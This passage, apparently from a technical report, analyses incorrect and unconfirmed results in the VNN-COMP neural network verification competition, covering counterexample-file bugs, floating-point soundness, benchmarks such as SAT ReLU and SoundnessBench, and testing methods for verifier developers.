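Agate used its own parser for the new format, and its developer reports that the parser did not yet support strict inequalities. Whether an inequality is strict can change the answer, as with y ≥ 1 and y > 1 in the earlier example. The developer does not say whether Agate rejected files with strict inequalities or read ">" as "≥".

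Network files can cause similar trouble. A tool that meets an operator it does not support usually gives no answer, which costs points but does not produce an error. Agate, for example, could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input. Translating an unsupported operator into supported ones is riskier. In 2022 nnenum borrowed code from another project to convert max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest number in each group, into several ReLU layers. Such conversions can rest on the identity

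max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

For a = 3 and b = 5, the formula max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) gives 5 + 0 = 5. If a programmer swapped a and b inside the ReLU, the result would be 5 + 2 = 7, and the tool would verify a different network from the one in the file. The nnenum team reports no such mistake, and no team in these descriptions blames a penalty on a misread property or network.

### Writing the counterexample

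The best-documented errors arose after verification had finished. In 2022, α,β-CROWN received one penalty, for a violation it had found but not saved. In 2024, a similar problem affected hundreds of answers.

The organisers' original count for the 2024 regular track was 787 incorrect results, far more than the minimum of 33 that NeuralSAT's score alone implies. Marabou had 403, NeuralSAT 281, CORA 101 and nnenum 2. The counts for NeuralSAT and CORA include the penalties for correct results in an unexpected format, and the results for ACAS Xu show the pattern:

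| Tool, ACAS Xu 2024 | Accepted unsat | Accepted sat | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 138 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 134 | 7 | 36 |

NeuralSAT had almost exactly one penalty for each of the 47 violated properties and no accepted counterexamples. Its proofs, which required no extra file, were unaffected. CORA's results were less uniform, because the organisers accepted seven of its counterexamples. They do not say how these differed from the others.

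Duong and colleagues reproduce the corrected ranking. NeuralSAT's score rose from 0 to 1,113.1, which moved it from last place to second, and CORA's rose from 251.7 to 439.5. No other scores changed. A benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so NeuralSAT must have scored on all 12 benchmarks to exceed 1,100. The original statistics show it taking part in only eight. The correction must therefore have restored results for whole benchmarks as well as removing penalties.

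The organisers accepted part of the blame. In their conclusion, they mention some unclear output formats and problems with the parsing that computed the scores.

Agate's failure in 2026 had a different cause, because its counterexamples were wrong. Agate merges the network and the property into a single model whose output indicates whether an input is a violation. It then runs a simple attack that searches for violations and, at the same time, computes interval bounds while splitting the input range. When either method finds a violation, a post-processor prepares the input for the counterexample file. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reported a last-minute bug in this post-processor and has since fixed it.

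He does not describe the bug in detail, but a small mistake at this stage is enough to get a correct answer rejected. Suppose a tool searches the small network on a rescaled range from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for x = −1, and finds a real violation at 0. If the post-processor did not convert the number back, it would write x = 0 to the file. The organisers would then compute y = 0 and reject the answer.

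The bug probably explains most of Agate's 955 penalties, but it cannot easily explain all of them. At least 15 penalties were on properties without a valid counterexample, and at least 14 of these were on properties that α,β-CROWN had proved. If those proofs are correct, the properties have no violation that a post-processor could have corrupted, so Agate must have answered sat for some other reason. Shriver writes only that the bug contributed to the poor result, and he names no other cause of wrong answers.

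### Rounding inside the verifier

Rounding affects the verifier's calculations as well as the organisers' check of a counterexample. A verifier that computes bounds in floating-point arithmetic can round an upper bound down to a value below the true maximum.

The effect is usually tiny, but a network can be built to enlarge it. Suppose someone rewrites the small network as

y = ReLU(x) + (10¹⁷ + 2·ReLU(−x)) − 10¹⁷.

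In exact arithmetic the output is unchanged, and x = −1 still gives 2. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ + 2 rounds to 10¹⁷ and the second neuron's contribution is lost. A verifier that computes its bounds in this order finds that y is at most 1 and answers unsat for y ≥ 1.5. A program that subtracts the two large numbers first still returns 2 at x = −1, so the unsat answer is false.

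In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors of this kind. They constructed networks that MIPVerify, which is complete in theory, wrongly certified as robust. They also showed that an attacker could add a backdoor to an ordinary network without the verifier detecting it. Small random changes to the network's weights were enough to defeat the attack.

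Those networks were artificial, but Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They looked for images that a complete verifier barely certified as robust. They then found inputs within the certified range that the network misclassified when run. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

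One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the upper bound for 10¹⁷ + 2 would then become 10¹⁷ + 16, and the bound for y would be 17 instead of 1. That bound is safe but too loose for a proof, so the tool would answer "unknown". Of the thirteen teams in 2026, only PyRAT's mentions soundness under floating-point arithmetic in its description, and only for calculations on ordinary processors. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2023 and 2024, but its 2026 machine had one, and the team writes that PyRAT uses it for larger networks.

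MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers depending on the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN supports both. Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller but does not guarantee that the computed bounds are valid.

Szász and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can perfectly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output that a real machine produces. In the rewritten network, for example, suppose x lies between −1 and −0.9, and a violation is any output of at most 0.5. The exact output is at least 1.8, so the property holds, but a machine that adds from left to right returns 0, which is a violation. The researchers built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

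A verifier that rounds carefully is sound by the older standard, but Szász and colleagues consider its answer reliable only if it also covers the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network. VNN-COMP follows neither standard consistently, since it checks counterexamples by running the network in one fixed environment but lets verifiers prove properties in exact arithmetic.

No report traces a particular penalty to rounding inside a verifier. In 2025, 51 unsat answers, not counting SobolBox's, became errors only because of the tolerance of one millionth, and rounding may have contributed to some of them. But 30 of the 51 were the false answers on SoundnessBench, which the teams have not explained in the reports.

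### The unexplained penalties of 2026

Ladner and colleagues don't explain the 140 penalties that NeuralSAT and nnenum received on safeNLP, and neither do the teams. The report also doesn't explain SuperSimple's 14 penalties on SAT ReLU. However, the tools' descriptions narrow down some of the possible causes.

The safeNLP networks are among the simplest in the competition, with 30 inputs, a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs. The nnenum team's changes for 2026 concern convolutions and residual connections, which the safeNLP networks don't have. Those changes cannot explain nnenum's 54 penalties on safeNLP unless they also affected shared code.

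For such small networks, NeuralSAT first looks for counterexamples with sampling and gradient methods, according to Duong and colleagues. It then passes the whole problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which can represent each ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1. It starts its own search only if the solver fails. The team added the solver step after the 2024 competition. In the team's rerun of that year's benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 safeNLP properties, up from 378, and found 648 violations, up from 640. The 86 penalties could have come from any of these three stages, or from the code that writes the file.

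The theory that the stricter input check caused these penalties rests partly on the version number of NeuralSAT's code, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same number, but the organisers or the team may have carried it over from the earlier report. They evidently did so in 2024, when the report listed the same number as in 2023 even though the team describes major changes between those two competitions, including a new restart strategy and the special treatment of stable neurons.

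For SuperSimple, a faulty counterexample is more likely than a wrong bound, but the report does not establish which occurred. The tool computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is based on, and α,β-CROWN solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances without an error. SuperSimple could still have used the library incorrectly.

SobolBox has a separate mode for benchmarks like this one, whose inputs must be exactly 0 or 1. This mode rounds the sample points and never returns unsat. SobolBox found 49 of the 50 violations and received no penalty. SuperSimple's description doesn't mention such rounding.

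### How many errors have a known cause

The table sorts the recorded errors by what teams and organisers have disclosed. It leaves out 2021, when the organisers had no counterexamples to check. The 2024 figures predate the corrections, and the 2025 figures include the tolerance.

| Edition | Incorrect results | Cause stated | Cause inferred from the tool's design | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
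| 2022 | at least 42 | 1 | 41 | 0 |
| 2023 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| 2024 | 787 | 382 | 0 | 405 |
| 2025 | 495 | 0 | 382 | 113 |
| 2026 | 1,135 | 941 | 2 | 192 |
| Total | at least 2,530 | 1,324 (52%) | 425 (17%) | 781 (31%) |

The number 382 appears twice by coincidence. In 2024 it is the sum of NeuralSAT's and CORA's penalties, and in 2025 it is the number of SobolBox's refuted answers on safeNLP. The "stated" column is an upper limit, because the organisers do not say how many penalties the 2024 correction removed, and Agate's bug may explain fewer than 941 errors.

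All 1,324 errors with a stated cause involve counterexample files or output formats. Another 425 errors, whose cause is inferred, come from CGDTest and SobolBox, which answered unsat without a proof. These reports explain none of the penalised false unsat answers from tools that try to prove unsat. The only explained fault in such a tool's proofs, Marabou's on ViT, never led to a penalty.

Marabou's 403 penalties from 2024 make up more than half of the unexplained errors. The footnote about Gurobi cannot explain them, because ViT was not in the regular track that year. The correction for NeuralSAT and CORA does not seem to have affected them either, since Marabou's score stayed at 751.0. NeuralSAT has the second-largest number of unexplained errors, with 146 over three editions.

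## Which wrong answers does the competition fail to detect?

VNN-COMP counts an unsat answer as correct unless some tool submits a valid counterexample. If every tool misses the violation, a false unsat earns the same 10 points as a real proof, and the published results don't distinguish the two.

Violations can be very easy to miss. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = 4000·(ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + ReLU(x − 0.501))

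Suppose a network takes one input between 0 and 1, and its output is zero except when the input is between 0.5 and 0.501, where the output rises to 2 and falls back to zero. If any output of at least 1.5 is a violation, the correct answer is sat. A gradient search finds the violation only if it starts on this spike, because the output is flat everywhere else. With 1,000 random starting points, it misses the spike with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

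If five tools searched independently, the chance that all of them missed the spike would be less than 1%. If the spike were a hundred times narrower, each tool would miss it 99% of the time, and all five would miss it 95% of the time. More entrants therefore help find moderately hidden violations but hardly help find well-hidden ones. Real tools search less independently, since many of them run some version of projected gradient descent.

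### Benchmarks without a known violation

On four of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, no tool had an accepted counterexample. The table adds up the results that Ladner and colleagues list for these four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Instances | Accepted unsat answers, all tools | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image classifiers) | 200 | 587 | 123 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 778 | 194 |
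| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 252 | 66 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 18 | 64 | 18 |
| Total | 484 | 1,681 | 401 |

These 1,681 answers make up 13% of the unsat answers that earned points that year. Most are probably correct, but the organisers had no counterexample to refute any that were wrong.

In 2026, a program that printed "unsat" for every instance without opening the network file would have scored 100 on each of the four benchmarks and 73.3 on LinearizeNN, where only one of 60 properties is violated. Penalties would have cancelled nearly all its points on the other benchmarks, but negative benchmark totals count as zero. The program would have finished with at least 473 points overall, ahead of SobolBox (450.8) and Agate (0) and just behind nnenum (489.3).

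Some benchmarks lack violations because their creators removed them. Members of the α,β-CROWN team, who created the ViT benchmark, attacked each candidate image using projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. They discarded every image that this attack broke or that simple bound propagation could already prove. The remaining instances are hard, which makes them useful for comparing strong tools, but the discarded violations were the most likely to expose a false proof.

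For CIFAR-100, the same team instead kept a share of instances with known adversarial examples, about 18%, so that unsound results might show up. In 2026, the leading tools found 33 violations among the 200 instances.

### SobolBox: true answers without proofs

SobolBox, the entry by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, openly answers unsat without a proof. It gives this answer when the range of outputs it has found by sampling and optimisation contains no violation.

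SobolBox uses two optimisers. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate inputs towards the best ones found so far, and a local method called L-BFGS-B then refines individual candidates. The tool also searches around each optimum for nearby violations. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 version as having the local refinement but not the particle swarm.

On the spike network, a hundred evenly spread points lie about 0.01 apart, ten times the width of the spike. They would most likely all land on the flat part, where the network outputs zero. The optimisers would then have no slope to follow, and the tool would return unsat.

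Even so, SobolBox had a good record in 2026, with 204 accepted unsat answers and only two penalties. It scored 100 on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and TLL Verify Bench.

| Benchmark | Inputs per network | SobolBox's accepted unsat answers | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 | 139 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 59 | 59 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| cGAN | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Collins RUL CNN | 400 to 800 | 1 | 45 |

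α,β-CROWN decided every instance of these benchmarks except one on cGAN. Unless some counterexample passed only within tolerance, it therefore proved 203 of the 204 properties that SobolBox said hold. The remaining answer may also be true, but neither α,β-CROWN's proofs nor a counterexample settles it.

All but one of the 204 answers concern networks with two to five inputs, where sampling works best. Trying ten values of each input requires 100 combinations for TLL Verify Bench, which has two inputs, and 100,000 for ACAS Xu, which has five. For safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it would require 10³⁰, far too many to try. SobolBox had no accepted unsat answers on safeNLP.

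The unsat answers that SobolBox's own method cannot justify were nearly all correct, but they added little for a user because other tools had already proved the same properties. They still earned SobolBox about 224 of its 450.8 points.

### Should a probabilistic guarantee count as a proof?

NNV's optional method, conformal prediction, raises the same problem in a milder form. The basic version draws random inputs from the allowed range, runs the network on them and records the outputs. It then sets a bound that contains nearly all of these outputs. If another input is drawn the same way, its output will fall within the bound with a probability the user chooses in advance.

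This is a real mathematical guarantee, unlike SobolBox's, but it applies to a random input, while the property must hold for every input. In the spike network, the output is 1.5 or more only when x is between 0.500375 and 0.500625, so a random input gives an output below 1.5 with a probability of 99.975%. A method that guarantees 99.9% could correctly report success even though the property is false.

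Such answers arguably deserve some credit, especially on networks too large for exact methods. If a network's inputs vary because of random sensor noise, an engineer may learn more from a 99.9% guarantee than from "unknown", which scores nothing. But the guarantee is much less useful against an attacker, who can choose the one input in 4,000 that causes harm.

Under the competition's own definitions, probabilistic unsat answers should not count as proofs. The rules award 10 points for a "property proven", and unsat means that no violating input exists. Tools also cannot attach a probability to an answer, so readers cannot tell which of NNV's 1,028 accepted unsat answers in 2026 were probabilistic.

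The option may explain the 19 unsat answers that NNV lost on CIFAR-100 under the 2025 tolerance, since a method that covers most inputs but not all could produce such errors. The team doesn't say whether it used the option there.

### ACT's 200 answers on ViT

ACT produced the largest set of unconfirmed answers in 2026. It received credit for proving all 200 properties on ViT, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20.

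No published evidence shows that any of ACT's 200 answers is wrong. α,β-CROWN's proofs support 123 of them, so at most 77 came from ACT alone. All 200 properties may well hold, because both networks were trained to resist attacks at least as strong as the ones in the test, and the images on which a thorough attack succeeded were then removed.

But this also means that the score is little evidence of ACT's soundness. A faulty tool that closed every region without checking it would have earned the same 2,000 points. According to the benchmark's description, this version may fail to reflect soundness issues in verifiers because most violations were filtered out.

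ACT's results on other benchmarks don't settle the question. It proved 120 properties on MalBeWare, one fewer than the best tools, and 90 of 96 on ReluSplitter, but only 35 on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. On SAT ReLU it proved one of the 50 properties that hold. This unevenness is a reason to look closer, but it isn't evidence of an error, because a tool's method can suit one type of network particularly well. ACT's seven penalties on distribution shift would matter more if they were for false unsat answers, but the totals don't show whether they were.

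The team doesn't explain the ViT result in its description of ACT. It lists the benchmark among those it entered and says that, in general, ACT computes bounds and refines them by branch and bound. It doesn't say how ACT handles softmax or the multiplications inside a transformer, the operations that make these networks difficult to verify. The team describes one safeguard, in which ACT runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values fall within its computed bounds.

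Marabou's 200 accepted proofs on the same benchmark, ViT, in 2023 later turned out to be unsound. A perfect score on this benchmark can therefore pass the official evaluation even when the proofs are unsound, although Marabou's case is not evidence about ACT's code.

ACT's answers also lowered other tools' scores, because they raised the maximum on the ViT benchmark from 1,230 to 2,000 points. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 instead of 100, and Vibecheck scored 55.5 instead of 90.2. Without ACT's answers, no ranks would have changed, and ACT would have been tenth with 550.3 points instead of 650.3. Counterexamples to 13 of the 200 properties would be enough to make ACT's ViT total negative.

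### SAT ReLU: logical formulas turned into networks

One way to detect more wrong answers is to build problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for SAT ReLU. He generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, then translated each into a network instead of training one.

The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, each of which is true or false. A formula is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of its parts to be true. For two variables a and b, these four clauses have no solution:

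(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b)

Each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause. Setting both variables to false, for example, breaks the first.

The network has one input per variable (1 for true, 0 for false), one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and two outputs. Manino's description gives the number of neurons and the purpose of each part but not the weights. The construction below has the same size and does the same job.

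One neuron per clause detects whether the clause fails. For the clause "a or b", the neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both inputs are 0 and zero if at least one of them is 1. For a part with "not", 1 − b takes the place of b. The first output subtracts all these neurons from 1:

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

If a and b are 0 or 1, y₁ reaches 1 exactly when no clause fails. But the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1. At a = b = 0.5, all four neurons are zero, so y₁ is 1 even though the formula has no solution.

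The second output closes this loophole with two more neurons per variable:

y₂ = ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(b) − 2·ReLU(b − 0.5)

Each variable adds zero to the second output, y₂, when its value is 0 or 1, and a positive amount when it is between them. At a = b = 0.5, y₂ is 1. A counterexample must satisfy y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so this point is not one. A valid counterexample therefore exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

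This gives the correct answer for all 100 instances, regardless of the tools' results. In 2026, however, the known answers would not have exposed any additional false proofs, because eight tools found valid counterexamples for all 50 formulas with a solution. Under the ordinary rule, those counterexamples were enough to refute any false unsat result.

The violations are rather easy to find. A random assignment satisfies a clause of three parts with probability 7/8, so a formula with 20 variables and 20 such clauses has on average 2²⁰ · (7/8)²⁰ solutions, about 73,000 among a million assignments. A tool that tries random combinations of 0 and 1 would soon find one. Formulas with more clauses per variable are harder. NNV and n2v found all 50 violations and proved none of the 50 properties that hold.

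Easy violations make a weak test of soundness, because a tool's initial search finds them before its proof procedure starts.

### SoundnessBench: training a network to hide its mistakes

SoundnessBench addresses this weakness with classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained to give a wrong answer at a chosen input, while making that input hard to find. A verifier that answers unsat for such a network must be wrong, even if no search finds the input.

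They started with random points, gave each a random label, and allowed every input value to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the points, they chose a hidden counterexample and a wrong class for it. Each value of the counterexample differs from the original point's by at least 98% of the permitted change, so the counterexample sits close to a corner of the allowed range. They planted no counterexample for the other points, so that developers could not assume every answer should be sat.

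The training has two goals that work against each other. The first is to make the network choose the wrong class at the planted input. If s_right and s_wrong are its scores there for the correct and the wrong class, this part of the training minimises

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01).

This expression is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so minimizing it does not increase the lead further. A larger lead would make the mistake easier to find with an attack.

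The second goal is for the network to give the right answer everywhere else. In each round, Zhou and colleagues use projected gradient descent to search for inputs that the network misclassifies, then train the network to classify them correctly. When they trained on only the newest inputs, the network started to fail again on those from earlier rounds, so they kept the inputs from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them.

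Both techniques were necessary in trials on one architecture. No counterexamples stayed hidden when training kept only the latest round or the last ten. With 300 rounds, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden, depending on the setting. Without the limit on the lead, the average was at most 1.2.

After training, they attacked every network again with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. All 260 planted inputs had become real counterexamples, and the attacks failed to find 206 of them. The collection has 26 networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks and small vision transformers. It also has 260 instances with no planted counterexample.

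The surviving counterexamples occupy tiny regions, much like the spike. In one network with 25 inputs, each of which can change by 0.5, a planted counterexample was on average only 0.00026 away from an input that the network classifies correctly.

### The bugs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these networks with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The table shows how many of the 206 false properties each verifier reported as proved. Dashes mark networks that the verifier could not handle.

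| Verifier | Average pooling (20) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformers (20) | All others (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
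| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of each window. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning.

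For example, suppose a window of width two slides over the numbers 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 in steps of three and averages the numbers it covers. It covers the first two numbers and then the last two, so the averages are 0 and 4. A program that assumes steps of two covers the third and fourth numbers instead of the last two, and gets 0 and 2. Both step sizes produce two outputs, so the program doesn't crash, but its upper bound is half the true value.

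auto_LiRPA's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected the interaction with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. The 19 false proofs on vision transformers are further evidence against Marabou's perfect ViT score in 2023.

The faulty α,β-CROWN code came from the team's repository for VNN-COMP 2024, where the tool had no incorrect results in the regular track. A tool can therefore have a clean record in the competition and still contain a bug that produces false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different universities, but they made the same mistake on the same networks. When two tools share a library, as these do, their agreement is weaker evidence that a result is correct than it appears.

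### SoundnessBench in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench for VNN-COMP. In 2025, this benchmark revealed the 30 false unsat answers from CORA and NeuralSAT, but only in the ranking that used a tolerance.

The 2026 version has 60 instances and again includes properties that hold.

| Tool, 2026 | Accepted unsat | Accepted sat | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
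| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

Five tools had 14 accepted unsat answers each, which suggests that 14 properties hold and 46 are violated. If so, all eight of NeuralSAT's penalties were on violated properties, as was the one penalty α,β-CROWN received on its own team's benchmark. These penalties could still be for either false proofs or rejected counterexamples. If the planted inputs again lie close to the edge of the allowed range, a small rounding error could push one outside it, and the 2026 rules allow no tolerance for that. CORA, which had 18 answers refuted the year before, had no penalties.

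α,β-CROWN found far more of these violations than most of its rivals. Its team knows how the benchmark works, and a search that concentrates on the corners of the allowed range would have an advantage if the method of planting hasn't changed. The team's descriptions of the tool mention no such search, and Vibecheck, from a different university, found 39 violations as well.

The benchmark's dependence on these counterexamples is itself a problem, because the organisers do not score answers against the planted inputs. If α,β-CROWN had not found the violations in 2025, CORA and NeuralSAT might have kept their points under both rankings. In 2026 the organisers were still only planning to explore the use of known answers. Running the networks on the planted inputs would also avoid most disputes about rounding. Zhou and colleagues' training aims for the wrong class to lead by 0.01, a hundred times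 the 2026 output tolerance, whereas a tool's search may stop at a much narrower violation nearby.

### What planted counterexamples can miss

Even though the correct answers are known, SoundnessBench exposes a bug only if the tool reaches a verdict. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, they made the tools drop a random share of the regions created by branch and bound. The first false proofs appeared only when that share was between 38% and 45%.

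A verifier that skips almost a third of its regions could still time out on these instances, just as a sound one might. Each split turns one region into two. If the verifier drops a share β of the regions and its bounds close none, the number of regions grows by a factor of 2(1 − β) in each round. At β = 0.3 the factor is 1.4, so the number keeps growing until time runs out. It stops growing only at β = 0.5, or at a somewhat smaller β if the bounds close some regions.

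Another experiment shrank the allowed input range and the bounds inside the network. The planted counterexamples lie within 2% of the edge of the input range, so shrinking it by a little over 2% excludes them. Yet no false proofs appeared until the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool.

Zhou and colleagues also kept the networks small, because verifiers would run out of time on larger ones and a timeout reveals no bug. Most of the networks have 25 or 75 inputs and some have only ten, while CIFAR-100 images have 3,072. Even at this size, in many settings the verifiers proved few of the properties that had no planted counterexample. The benchmark could miss bugs that appear only in large networks, such as those caused by memory limits or accumulated rounding errors.

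Hiding the planted inputs also works only against the attacks that Zhou and colleagues tried. A new search method may find the inputs, and a tool that uses it will answer sat before its proof procedure has to do much. They recommend retraining the networks whenever a verifier adopts a stronger attack. The two leading tools found 45 and 39 violations in 2026, which suggests that the competition's version may soon need retraining, although it's unclear from the results whether the initial search or branch and bound found them.

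A more immediate limit is that the 2026 version has only two networks. They use fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLU, and one has residual connections. The bugs that Zhou and colleagues found were in average pooling, tanh and vision transformers, so this version could not have exposed any of them. It also cannot test how a tool handles the transformers in ViT.

Six of the thirteen entrants, ACT, Agate, Bright, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox, have no results on SoundnessBench. They include the two tools whose unsat answers are most open to question, SobolBox because of its method and ACT because of its ViT score. The two vision transformers in Zhou and colleagues' original collection would test ACT more directly. They contain 20 planted counterexamples, and an unsat answer on any of those instances would prove a soundness bug.

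## How can tool authors and organisers prevent wrong answers?

Tool authors can test a verifier for bugs before the deadline, or have it output a proof that another program can check. Testing takes less work and would have caught most of the mistakes whose causes are known. But a checked proof can establish that a particular unsat answer is true, which tests cannot do.

### Comparing verifiers and shrinking the failure

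The simplest test is to run several verifiers on the same instance and look for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answer beforehand. VNN-COMP makes this comparison once a year, but developers can make it every night, using the published benchmarks or thousands of small random networks that take a second each to verify.

A developer with only one verifier can compare its answers on related problems. If the tool proves a property for a range of inputs, it should never find a violation in part of that range. Reordering the neurons within a layer shouldn't change the answer either. These tests can expose a lost region, because a small change to the problem often changes which region the tool loses.

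Comparison doesn't help when two tools share a fault, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with average pooling.

A contradiction also doesn't show where the bug is, and nobody can trace a calculation through tens of thousands of neurons by hand. DelBugV, a tool by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz, therefore shrinks the failing instance automatically. It simplifies the network, for example by removing neurons or merging layers, and keeps each change only if the faulty verifier and a reference verifier still disagree. The reference verifier is needed because the old counterexample may no longer be valid for the changed network.

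DelBugV shrinks a network that triggers a verifier bug by removing neurons and checking that the bug still occurs. If the verifier mishandles one of 128 hidden neurons and each step removes half of those remaining, seven successful steps leave a single neuron. Elsaleh and Katz tried the tool on four verifiers that had given wrong results at VNN-COMP 2021, and it made some failing instances up to 99% smaller. The developer can then keep the small network as a permanent test. However, DelBugV can only start once someone has found a failure.

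### Checking the bounds against real runs

As a safeguard, ACT compares sampled runs of the network with the computed bounds, which can reveal bugs without a second verifier or a violated property. In a description reprinted by Ladner and colleagues, ACT's developers say this check is meant to detect unsoundness in the verifier's code.

In the small network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, the output reaches 2. Suppose the tool has the bug described earlier, where a programmer forgets the constant in the upper line for ReLU, and so computes y ≤ 1/2. At x = 0.8 the network returns 0.8, so the bound must be wrong. Every x below −0.25 or above 0.5 exposes the bug. These values make up 62.5% of the range, so ten random inputs would all miss it only about once in 18,000 tries.

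The check can find a bug even when the tool's answer is correct. For the violation y ≥ 2.5, unsat is correct, so no rival tool could refute it, but x = 0.8 still reveals the bug. A developer who compares the values layer by layer also learns where the first wrong bound appears. A single run would have caught the average-pooling bug in the earlier example with the numbers 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, where the second output is 4 but the faulty upper bound is 2.

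But random samples often miss bounds that are only slightly too tight. If the tool computed y ≤ 1.99 in the small network, only inputs below −0.995 would expose the error, and a hundred random inputs would miss it 78% of the time.

Random sampling is less likely to expose faulty bounds in large networks, because random inputs rarely push a neuron near its limits. For example, a neuron that averages 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1, has a true maximum of 1, but for random inputs the average nearly always lies within 0.02 of 0.5. No realistic number of random samples would expose a faulty upper bound of 0.6. A developer can catch more faulty bounds by testing the corners of the input range, or by using gradient descent to push individual neurons as high and as low as possible.

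The check also misses a lost region if it only compares samples with the bounds for the regions the tool has kept. Suppose the tool splits the small network at zero and drops the left half. Its bounds for the right half are correct, so every sample from that half falls within them. To catch this bug, the developer must sample the whole original range and check that each sample belongs to a region the tool has closed. The check would then fail on an input such as x = −0.6, which belongs to no closed region.

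### Testing the file that the organisers will read

Most of the penalties with a known cause came from counterexample files and output formats, which neither of these tests examines. Developers can catch such problems by testing the whole process. They run the tool through its competition script, read back the file it wrote, run the network on the input in that file and apply the organisers' rules, which since 2026 have allowed no tolerance on the inputs.

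Agate's developer writes that his improved test suite should now detect such regressions. Some verifiers also check their own results as they run. For example, alabsystems' *ny*, an open-source verifier still in early development, runs the network on every counterexample before reporting it.

The organisers publish an evaluation platform that lets teams test their tools before the competition. It runs the benchmarks in a Docker container, a packaged software environment that imitates the competition's machines. Ladner and colleagues explain that running every submission on rented machines had become expensive, and that local tests allow thorough testing at no cost to the organisers. Such tests would reveal a missing file or an unexpected format, but not a false proof unless the developer had a counterexample to compare it with.

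The table shows which tests would probably have caught some of the faults discussed so far.

| Fault | Comparing verdicts | Sampled values against bounds | Rerunning the submitted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling with the wrong step | not between tools that share the library | yes | no |
| Lost region | if another tool finds the violation | only with samples from the whole range | no |
| "Or" read as "and" in the property | unless both tools share the parser | no | no |
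| Violation found but not saved (α,β-CROWN, 2022) | no, the verdict was right | no | yes |
| Corrupted counterexamples (Agate, 2026) | mostly no, the verdicts were right | no | yes |

### Vibecheck's clean record

Vibecheck came second in 2026 without a penalty in either track. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they instructed an AI system to write the code. They used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

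The resulting tool is complex. It combines bound propagation with two more detailed ways of describing sets of values (zonotopes and star sets), an integer-programming solver, and a branch-and-bound procedure for graphics processors that the developers think may be new. They list these techniques in the competition report but don't describe how they tested the tool's answers.

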